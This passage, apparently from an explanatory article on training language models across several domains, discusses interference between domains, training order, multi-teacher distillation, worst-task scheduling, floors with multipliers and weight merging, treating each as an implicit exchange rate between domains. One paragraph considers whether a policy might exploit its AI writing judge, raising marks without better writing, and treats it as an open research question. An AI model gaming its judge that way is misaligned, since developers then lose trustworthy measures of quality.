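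The changes were small. In each single-domain specialist, 77% to 89% of the parameters moved by less than a ten-millionth, and the neurons that changed most were largely different for each domain. The neurons most active on each domain overlap much more. Ding and colleagues took the most active 10% in each layer for each domain and, for each pair of domains, divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This ratio was 0.515 for mathematics and question answering, so the two sets shared about 68% of their members. For writing paired with each of the other domains, it was between 0.263 and 0.296, or 42% to 46% shared. Unrelated sets would share about 10%, so writing overlaps with mathematics less than question answering does, but still far more than chance would produce.

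To test whether the shared neurons caused the loss in math accuracy, the researchers undid part of the question-answering training. They picked neurons that both domains used heavily and that question-answering training had changed a lot, against the direction of the earlier mathematics training. Resetting these neurons, 1.3% of the units, recovered 20.4% of the lost math accuracy, while resetting a random 1.3% recovered nothing. A wider selection, 9.8% of the units including parts of the attention layers, recovered 57.4% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. This is stronger evidence than the overlaps because the researchers changed the model instead of only measuring it.

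The evidence on curvature is more mixed. At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature along the selected direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times that along random directions, as the explanation predicts, but by the end of the question-answering stage it had turned negative.

### Transfer and interference

*Transfer* means that training on one domain improves another, and *interference* means that it makes the other worse. Training on code alone transferred strongly to mathematics, raising the math score from 43.19 to 59.63, about 70% of the gain from training on mathematics itself. Code and mathematics changed the neurons they both affected most in similar directions throughout the network. For question answering and mathematics, the directions were similar in some middle layers but opposite in a few early ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that the direction of the changes on shared neurons, not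 the amount of sharing, separates transfer from interference.

Still, whether training in one domain helps another can depend on what the model has already been trained on. Training on question answering alone raised the math score from 43.19 to 55.31, but the same kind of training lowered the score of a model already trained on mathematics. Perhaps question answering teaches general reasoning habits, which help a model that lacks them but disturb the finer adjustments made by earlier mathematics training. Training on writing lowered the math score of the starting model by 3.41 points and that of the model trained on question answering by 2.24, but did not lower it for the model trained on mathematics.

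Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found equally large effects of training order with right-or-wrong rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and multiple-choice science. The model scored 82.8 in mathematics when trained only on mathematics, and 38.3 in science when trained only on science. Training on mathematics and then science gave higher scores in both, 83.3 and 40.8, while the reverse order gave lower ones, 77.8 and 25.4. A developer who had tried only the reverse order might have concluded that the domains conflict, although the first order shows that one model can do well at both.

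In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the best order for training on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing without testing every order. For each pair of tasks, they measured how much training on one changed the logarithm of accuracy on the other. They assumed that this effect stays the same throughout training, and chose the order with the best predicted total. That order was code, mathematics, question answering, then creative writing, and Ding and colleagues later used it too.

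Li and colleagues call the constant effect a "toy" assumption, and the later experiment contradicts it. Question answering raised the logarithm of math accuracy by 0.25 from the starting model but lowered it by 0.10 after the mathematics stage.

The total also implies an exchange rate between domains, the same one as in a product of the scores. Li and colleagues' starting model scored 29.6 on code and 74.2 on writing, and at those levels one point of code counts as much as 2.5 points of writing.

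### Joint training or one domain at a time?

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to compare their ordered training with joint training, which mixes all four domains in every batch. The specialist column shows results for four separate models, each tested in the domain it was trained on.

| | Start | Specialist | Joint training | Code, mathematics, questions, writing in turn |
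|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| Code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Question answering | 41.5 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Creative writing | 74.2 | 78.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

Training on the domains in turn beat joint training in all four rows, so this comparison needs no exchange rate between domains. (The 6.2% improvement that Li and colleagues report is in the plain average of the four rows.) But when Ding and colleagues used the same order, their average was lower than with joint training, 64.25 against 65.62, mainly because mathematics scores fell. The studies used different models and data, and an order that works well for one model evidently need not work for another.

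Part of the explanation may be *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics or code lowered entropy on every task, while training on creative writing raised it. They imitated these effects by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A writing specialist trained at a low temperature scored 82.5 instead of 78.3, close to the best model, but a question-answering specialist trained at a slightly raised temperature fell from 51.4 to 13.9. So writing may benefit from earlier training on code because that training makes the model's word choices less random, even if it teaches the model nothing about writing.

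Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, drew the opposite lesson from entropy. They trained models on mathematics and general chat, and tested chat partly with a creative-writing benchmark. They recommend training on chat first, because mathematics leaves the model with too little variety to learn chat well afterwards. With a Qwen model, chat first was better by 2.7 points in chat and 0.4 in mathematics. With a Llama model, chat first was better by 3.9 points in mathematics, but the chat average was −0.1, compared with 31.0 for mathematics first. Most of that gap came from a general chat test that allows negative scores, where the model got −35.0 instead of 25.7. On creative writing it got 28.3 instead of 38.3, a serious loss but much smaller than the drop in the average.

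Cai and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat still fell short of one trained on mathematics alone. Unlike Ding and colleagues, they often found that the two domains' gradients opposed each other. In each component of the network, they removed the part of each domain's gradient that opposed the other's. For the Qwen model, this raised the chat average from 38.0 to 50.6 and the math average from 58.9 to 60.0. Ordinary joint training had therefore stopped short of the Pareto frontier, and some of the apparent trade-off was avoidable. For the Llama model, chat rose by 9.4 points and mathematics fell by 0.6, so a small trade-off remained.

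Some joint training does almost no harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained jointly on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. It beat the corresponding specialist model on both mathematics tests, both instruction-following tests and the tool-use test, but scored about two points lower on code. On a 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 81.20 against the specialist's 77.66. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400, so the joint model had more training overall but saw less of each domain. Practice in one domain seems to have substituted for practice in another.

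A program can check all five domains, unlike poems, but this alone does not explain the result. Yu and colleagues also used checkable domains, and joint training did worse than separate training in all five. With an 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics averaged 60.5 instead of 64.7, code 29.9 instead of 34.8 and tool use 56.4 instead of 61.8, while science and safety hardly differed. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports another 4-billion-parameter model that did clearly worse under joint training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. Whether rewards are checkable is therefore a poor guide to whether the domains will interfere.

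### The price of repairing mathematics

After the model had finished all four stages, Ding and colleagues trained it again on mathematics for 135 steps, compared with 525 for the mathematics specialist. The retrained model's math score rose from 57.66 to 66.04. The ability returned too quickly to have been lost in any deep sense. The table compares this refresher with joint training and with a refresher that mixed all four domains.

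| | Specialist | Joint training | Mixed refresher | Mathematics refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.84 | 64.80 | 63.54 | 66.04 |
| Code | 52.67 | 48.61 | 51.09 | 51.05 |
| Question answering | 63.31 | 62.11 | 62.56 | 62.49 |
| Creative writing | 86.24 | 86.97 | 86.08 | 85.96 |
| Average | 67.27 | 65.62 | 65.82 | 66.39 |

The mathematics refresher produced a single model that scored within two points of each specialist in that specialist's own domain. Most of the earlier 8.83-point drop in mathematics came from the schedule, not from an unavoidable trade-off with good writing.

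The remaining differences require trading one domain against another. Of the three single models, the one with the mathematics refresher has the highest average, but the jointly trained model writes better and the model with the mixed refresher is slightly ahead in three domains. Ranking them by the average gives a point on the judge's writing scale the same weight as one more correct math answer in a hundred. If a writing point counted more than about four times as much as a point in any other domain, the jointly trained model would rank first.

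Less extreme weights reverse other comparisons. By the plain average, the model was better straight after the mathematics stage (64.79) than at the end of the sequence (64.25), after the question answering and writing stages. That ranking reverses if a writing point counts for more than 1.42 points in the other domains, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer a weight of 1 to a weight of 1.5. Across all the models in the two tables, writing scores span only 5.5 points, while math scores span almost 24. A developer who believed that both ranges reflect equally important differences would give writing points more than four times the weight of math points.

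The number of tests per domain also matters. Yu and colleagues average ten benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in tool use, so a one-point gain on every mathematics benchmark adds three times as much to their overall score as a one-point gain in tool use. Even if training never compared two domains, choosing between the finished models by their average score would reintroduce an exchange rate between the domains.

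### Which scores rise most?

If one domain's score is easier to raise than another's, most of the progress in joint training might come in that domain. Both experiments that included creative writing fit this pattern. The table shows each domain's gain from joint training as a share of the specialist's gain in that domain.

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 91% | none (0.7 points below the start) |
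| Code | 82% | 38% |
| Question answering | 55% | 74% |
| Creative writing | 119% | 215% |

Writing is the only domain in which joint training beat the specialist in both experiments. Ding and colleagues' writing specialist also reached its best validation score sooner than the others, after 120 steps compared with 525 to 705.

A narrow, checkable task can show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues included logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on these puzzles alone raised logic accuracy by 76.6 points, from 21.1% to 97.7%, while training on mathematics alone raised mathematics accuracy by 25.7 points. These figures come from tests during training, and the final tests gave somewhat different levels. In the final tests, a model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4 in logic, compared with 88.1 for the logic specialist, and 80.4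 in mathematics, compared with 82.8 for the mathematics specialist.

Which domain gained most depends on how one measures a gain. Ding and colleagues' jointly trained model improved by 21.6 points in mathematics and 4.5 in writing. Writing gained most only if one measures progress relative to the specialist, which is itself a choice of unit.

A fast-rising score does not prove that the policy is exploiting its judge by raising its marks without improving its work. A correct answer to a logic puzzle is correct however easily the model learned to find it. Exploitation is a more serious concern for writing, because AI judges supplied the reward and Ding and colleagues used the same judge for the test. It would help settle the question if readers compared stories from before and after training without knowing which were which. If the judge's marks had risen but the readers saw no improvement,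 while math accuracy held up on new problems, the policy would have exploited the writing score more than the math score. Neither experiment included such a comparison.

### GPT-5.2 and neglected writing

Commercial developers face the same choices at a much larger scale. At an OpenAI town hall for developers in January 2026, chief executive Sam Altman answered a question about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Altman explained that OpenAI had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

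In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins asked whether the episode meant that skill in one domain will start to come at the expense of others. Altman described only how the company divided its staff and attention, which could have hurt the writing even if the rewards for code and prose never conflicted. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 are also different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any reward.

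The small-model experiments suggest that a model can train on code and mathematics without its writing getting much worse. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, training on code alone lowered the writing score from 82.44 to 82.40, and training on mathematics alone lowered it to 81.38. Li and colleagues found that training on code lowered the writing score by 2.6 points, while training on mathematics did not lower it. The largest drop in their experiment, from 74.2 to 63.0, came from training on questions with short factual answers.

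To find out whether improving GPT-5.2's code had made its prose worse, OpenAI would have to train two versions of one model with the same total effort on code, and add writing training to only one. If both coded equally well, the weak prose came from neglect. If the version with better prose coded worse, the trade-off would be real. Altman said that later GPT-5 versions would, "hopefully", write much better than GPT-4.5, and that even models built for coding should write well.

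## Can developers avoid setting an exchange rate?

A developer who doubts that poem scores and proof scores should be added together can try to avoid adding them. The developer can train a separate expert for each domain and have a single model learn from all of them, train on whichever domain the model is doing worst in, require a minimum standard in each domain, or combine models after training. All of these methods still trade quality on poems against quality on proofs at some point, but they differ in who decides the trade-off and whether it is visible.

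### One student, several experts

*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* keeps each domain's reward away from the others. Alibaba's *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) presents it as a way around both the interference in joint training and the order effects of training on one domain at a time. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted it. The method has three stages, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out in *MOPD*:

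1. Developers fine-tune a starting model on examples from every domain.
2. They copy it once per domain and train each copy by reinforcement learning on that domain's reward alone. These copies are the experts.
3. Another copy, the student, answers prompts from all the domains and learns from the matching expert's token probabilities.

In the third stage the expert writes nothing. For each token in the student's answer, the trainer looks up the probability that the expert would have given it and computes

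A = ln(expert's probability / student's probability)

This log-ratio serves as the token's advantage. If the student wrote "gold" in a poem with probability 0.1 and the poetry expert gives it 0.3, the advantage is ln 3, or 1.1. If the expert gives it 0.05, the advantage is −0.69. Averaged over the student's own choices, the log-ratio is the KL divergence between student and expert with a minus sign. Training therefore minimizes

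Σ α_d KL(π‖π_d)

where π is the student, π_d is the expert for domain d, and α_d is that domain's share of the prompts. No poem mark or proof score appears in this formula.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model built this way. Its developers had verifiers for 13 domains and decided against training one policy on all of them, partly because the variance of the rewards differed so much. They trained six experts by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, on examples of successful work. The reward scales have little in common. A terminal task earns 1 or 0, a workplace document earns 1, 0.5 or 0 in a comparison with a reference document, and a Korean chat reply can earn up to 1.5 if it has the right length. In the merging stage the developers switched off all the verifier rewards, so the trainer never adds the chat reply's 1.5 to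 the terminal task's 1. (Some experts cover several domains, so those domains did share a reward scale in the second stage.)

### How the units come back

The scale of a reward can still affect the student, because it affects the expert's probabilities. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* that matching an expert is equivalent to maximizing the log-ratio between the expert and a fixed reference model, minus a KL penalty. If the expert has reached the best policy for its reward r_d and its own penalty strength β_d, the formula for that policy gives

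ln(π_d(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r_d(x, y)/β_d − ln Z(x)

The last term is an offset and drops out. The student is therefore maximizing the sum over domains of

α_d (average r_d / β_d − KL(π‖π_ref))

Suppose there are as many poem prompts as proof prompts, and that the poetry expert was trained on marks out of ten with β = 1 and the proof expert with β = 0.1. When the experts are merged, one valid proof counts as much as ten poem marks. Each expert's developers could choose β without thinking about the other domain, but merging turns their choices into an exchange rate. The formula is only a guide, because real training stops short of the best policy and often has no KL penalty. How far training has moved each expert from the starting model probably plays a similar role.

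*Beyond Teacher Assignment*, from September 2026, measured how unequal the feedback is from experts in mathematics, code and instruction following, at three model sizes. In the first training batch, the standard deviation of the log-ratios was 2.3 to 4.4 times that of the whole batch for instruction following, and about half that of the whole batch for mathematics. For the 4-billion-parameter student, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start, although its short answers contain only about 1% of the tokens.

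*Beyond Teacher Assignment* corrects this by multiplying each domain's advantages by the whole batch's standard deviation divided by the domain's own. It limits this multiplier to between 0.25 and 4. The table gives test scores for the 4-billion-parameter models.

| | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.2 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| Expert in that domain | 54.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
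| Standard distillation | 50.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| Normalized distillation | 54.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Merged weights (discussed below) | 53.8 | 44.4 | 61.4 | 53.2 |

Standard distillation made the student worse at mathematics, even though it had a good mathematics expert to learn from. Normalization improved all three domains, so a developer can prefer it without an exchange rate. Most of the gain came from lowering the multiplier for instruction following, which sat at its lower limit in most batches. Fixed multipliers of 2 for mathematics, 1 for code and 0.25 for instruction following did about as well at the two larger sizes. A developer could have set those multipliers openly before training.

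The same domain can also have too little influence. In *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the gradient, because the loss added up tokens and a proof or a program has many more of them than a short reply. The student achieved only 35.6% of the improvement that the separate experts had made over the starting model. Gao and colleagues rebalanced the token shares, shifted effort towards domains where the student was furthest from its expert, and refreshed the student's probabilities before each update. These changes raised the figure to 83.4%, with gains in all three domains.

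The way the loss averages tokens can't fully explain why the two experiments went wrong in opposite directions. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* calculates that instruction following would have supplied 88% of its gradient even with averaging over tokens. Normalization isn't a general solution either. When Gao and colleagues tried a simple form of it, training collapsed at step 74 because the method kept directing training effort to domains the student had already learned.

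Tian and colleagues found a case where the domains themselves conflicted. A 4-billion-parameter student that learned from a medical expert alone raised its medical score from 41.0 to 47.9. When it learned from a mathematics expert as well, the score fell to 39.5, below where it started. They addressed this by also running each answer through the other domain's expert. Training gives more weight to tokens on which the two experts would correct the starting model in the same direction, and less to tokens on which their corrections conflict. It then removes the part of each update that conflicts with the other expert's correction, but always keeps a set fraction of the update's length. With this method, the medical score reached 48.2, and the mathematics score also rose, from 46.0 to 47.6.

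The fraction sets how much progress in one domain the trainer gives up to protect another, so it is an exchange rate. With a smaller student, the guarded method beat the best competing method by 3.9 points in medicine but trailed it by 1.2 in mathematics. Tian and colleagues count this as the better result "when domains are weighted equally", but it is worse if a point in mathematics is worth more than about 3.2 points in medicine.

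### Training on the worst domain

A developer can direct training at whichever domain is furthest behind instead of weighing gains against each other. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-Task GRPO*. Their stated goal is to maximize the average reward while keeping the difference between any two tasks' rewards within a chosen amount, ε. They turn this goal into a contest in which the policy maximizes a weighted sum of the task rewards while an adversary picks the weights to make that sum small.

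After each step, tasks that score below the current weighted average gain weight. With scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 and equal weights, the average is 0.5, so the first task loses weight and the others gain it, the last one most. If ε is zero, nearly all the weight soon lands on a single task and stays there until another becomes worse. To prevent this, the algorithm adjusts the weights according to

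recent improvement + λ × reward

so a task gains weight if it is either scoring badly or improving slowly. A larger λ brings training closer to pure worst-task training. Since tied groups have no effect, the sampler keeps drawing prompts until the usable groups match the intended weights.

On nine sets of puzzles (three types at three difficulty levels), the method raised accuracy on the worst set by 16 percentage points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO. On a mixture of mathematics, science questions and abstract pattern puzzles, it beat DAPO by 12.6 points on the worst task, where DAPO reached 25%. Raising λ improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered the average, so by choosing λ the developer decides how much average accuracy to give up for a higher minimum.

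Calling one problem set the worst means comparing levels of performance across sets. Ramesh and colleagues use rewards that a program can check and leave other kinds of domain as an open problem. But even a success rate depends on which problems are in the test. In the nine-set experiment, the worst set was the hard version of a logic puzzle, and without that version the extra training would have gone elsewhere.

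With poems, the judge's strictness also matters. In the earlier model with one shared parameter t, poems average 8 − 4t² marks and the proof rate is 2t − t². If we divide the poem marks by ten, so that both scores run from 0 to 1, and train on the lower score, training stops where the two are equal, at t = 0.46, with both at 0.71. If a stricter judge takes two marks off every poem, the scores are equal at t = 0.33, with both at 0.56. By the original judge's marks, the poems have improved from 7.14 to 7.56, while the rate of valid proofs has dropped from 71% to 56%.

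A stricter judge that takes two marks off every poem would change the exchange rate here, although it would change nothing in ordinary training on a fixed mix of prompts, where a constant offset cancels. The weights must be such that a small change in t at the stopping point neither raises nor lowers the weighted sum. With those weights, one poem mark counts as much as a rise of 0.29 in the proof rate under the original judge, and 0.50 under the stricter one.

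Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of levels in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, which presents a method for setting how many prompts each domain gets during distillation. Different experts produce KL divergences of different sizes, so the divergence between student and expert, though the obvious measure, is not a reliable way to identify the worst domain. When the researchers used the raw values, code eventually received the whole budget, and instruction following received almost nothing even though it had slipped furthest from its own best level.

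Chen and colleagues therefore redefined the worst domain as the one whose divergence has risen most in proportion to its own lowest value. If divergence has risen from 0.02 to 0.03 in code and from 0.10 to 0.11 in instruction following, the rises are 50% and 10%, so code gets the extra prompts. This avoids comparing levels across domains, but it treats a 10% rise in one domain as equal to a 10% rise in any other. The method also limits the effect of noise and sudden spikes, and guarantees every domain a minimum share of prompts. It came first on five of six tests, including a mathematics competition where it scored 26.7 against 24.8 for the next best method, and lost the sixth, an instruction-following test, by 0.6 points. The method combines several changes, but removing only the new definition of "worst" lowered five of the six scores and raised the other.

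### A floor for each domain

A developer may not know how many proofs a poem is worth but still know that poems below a certain standard are unacceptable. The developer can then maximize the proof rate subject to a floor on the average poem mark. The floor refers only to poems, so if the judge switches from marks out of ten to marks out of a hundred and the floor moves from 7 to 70, the best policy stays the same.

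The usual way to train under such a condition is to maximize

proof rate + μ × (average poem mark − floor)

where μ is a *multiplier* that the trainer adjusts. It raises μ while the poems are below the floor and lowers it, to zero at the least, while they are above. For any given μ this is a weighted sum, in which one poem mark is worth a rise of μ in the proof rate. The multiplier is an exchange rate, and the floor determines it. In the model with the shared parameter t, it works out as (1 − t)/(4t) wherever the floor is just met.

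| Floor on the average poem mark | Rate of valid proofs | Multiplier μ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 7.9 | 0.29 | 1.33 |

A seemingly modest rise in the floor, from 7 to 7.9, more than quintuples the number of proof marks given up for each extra poem mark. The developer can see this in the multiplier during training. A developer who lowers the floor on seeing a multiplier of 1.33 has an opinion about the exchange rate, which seeing the multiplier helped to reveal. The task weights in Ramesh and colleagues' method also come from multipliers, in their case on the permitted gaps between tasks.

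A floor on poem quality and a fixed exchange rate respond differently when circumstances change. If a better training method makes good poems easier to produce, the floor stays the same and all the benefit goes to proofs, whereas maximizing a weighted sum might improve both. Once poems meet the floor, improving them further earns no credit. If there are floors in both domains, it may be impossible to meet both, and then somebody has to decide which to lower.

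A floor can also select a policy that no exchange rate would, as it did with policy Z earlier. A trainer that only adjusts μ would miss Z and alternate between X, which has good poems and few valid proofs, and Y, which has the reverse. Even here the floor determines how many proofs the developer gives up for acceptable poems, though not at a constant rate.

### Merging the weights, or letting users choose

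Developers can also combine the experts without any further training. *Task arithmetic* takes the change that training made to each expert's parameters and adds a multiple of it to the starting model:

θ = θ₀ + c₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + c₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting model, θ₁ the poetry expert and θ₂ the proof expert. Somebody has to choose the coefficients c₁ and c₂. Plain averaging of the two experts sets both coefficients to 0.5.

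The choice matters a lot. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with three experts, averaging achieved 33% of the experts' improvement over the starting model, task arithmetic 86%, and distillation 94%. But the coefficients don't set an exchange rate. Doubling c₁ doesn't double the value of a poem, and developers have to test a merged model to learn what it gives up. The task-arithmetic model matched its expert in instruction following but achieved only 73% of the possible gain in mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from the coefficients.

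Whether merging weights beats distillation can depend on the exchange rate. In the 4-billion-parameter results above, the merged model scored 3.2 points higher than normalized distillation in instruction following, 0.2 lower in mathematics and 1.0 lower in code. Its average is higher, but it would fall behind if points in mathematics and code each counted for more than about 2.7 times as much as points in instruction following.

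Ma and colleagues try to compare methods fairly by dividing each method's gain in a domain by the gain that domain's expert made. The instruction-following expert gained 23.5 points and the mathematics expert 9.3, so a point in mathematics counts as much as 2.5 points in instruction following. Joint training scores higher than task arithmetic on this measure (0.88 to 0.86), but lower on a plain average of the three domains (63.9 to 64.2).

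Because merging takes so little compute, a provider could make several mixtures and let users pick one. Vamplew and colleagues propose keeping the rewards separate during training so that priorities can change later, which would allow something similar. Users would need to see the results of each setting, such as an average poem mark of 7.56 with 56% of proofs valid, or 7.14 with 71%, because a control that runs from "poetry" to "proof" shows little about what they give up. Someone who chooses the second setting gives up 0.42 marks to raise the proof rate by about 0.16, and so values one poem mark at no more than a 0.38 increase in the proof rate.

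Users seem better placed than the developer to choose the mixture, since they know what they want the model for. But the provider still decides which mixtures to offer and which one applies to people who never choose. If many users share one model, as a company's staff might, they have to agree on a mixture, so they face the problem of combining their preferences instead of the problem of combining domains.

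The provider could go further and keep the experts separate, sending each prompt to the right one. Training on proofs would then not make the poems worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the separate experts averaged 32.4, slightly above the best single student at 31.2. But running several large models is often too expensive, and Chen and colleagues add that switching between them breaks up a conversation. Separate experts also share a training budget, so a developer who gives the proof expert another week of computing has decided that better proofs are worth more than the improvement in poems that week could have produced.

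### Who decides, and when?

| Design | Who sets the exchange rate | When | Can people see it? | How can they revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher distillation | the experts' trainers and whoever sets the prompt mix and loss, often unknowingly | while training the experts and the student | only by measuring each domain's feedback and gradient | rerun the merging stage with new weights |
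| Training on the worst domain | whoever picks the tasks and the scoring; the algorithm then updates the weights | throughout training | yes, if the trainer records the weights | change the scoring or λ and retrain |
| A floor for each domain | whoever picks the floor | before training, though the multiplier emerges during it | yes, in the multiplier | move the floor and retrain |
| Merging weights | whoever picks the coefficients | after training the experts | only by testing the merged model | merge again, without retraining |
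| Letting users choose | each user, within the provider's range | when using the model | if the provider publishes results for each setting | change the setting |

A developer can combine these designs. Once the experts exist, trying several exchange rates takes little extra compute, whether the developer merges the experts' weights or reruns the distillation. Floors let people say what they want without setting an exchange rate. The developer could distill three or four students with different domain weights, discard any that fall below the floors, and show the rest, with their scores in each domain, to the people who will use them.
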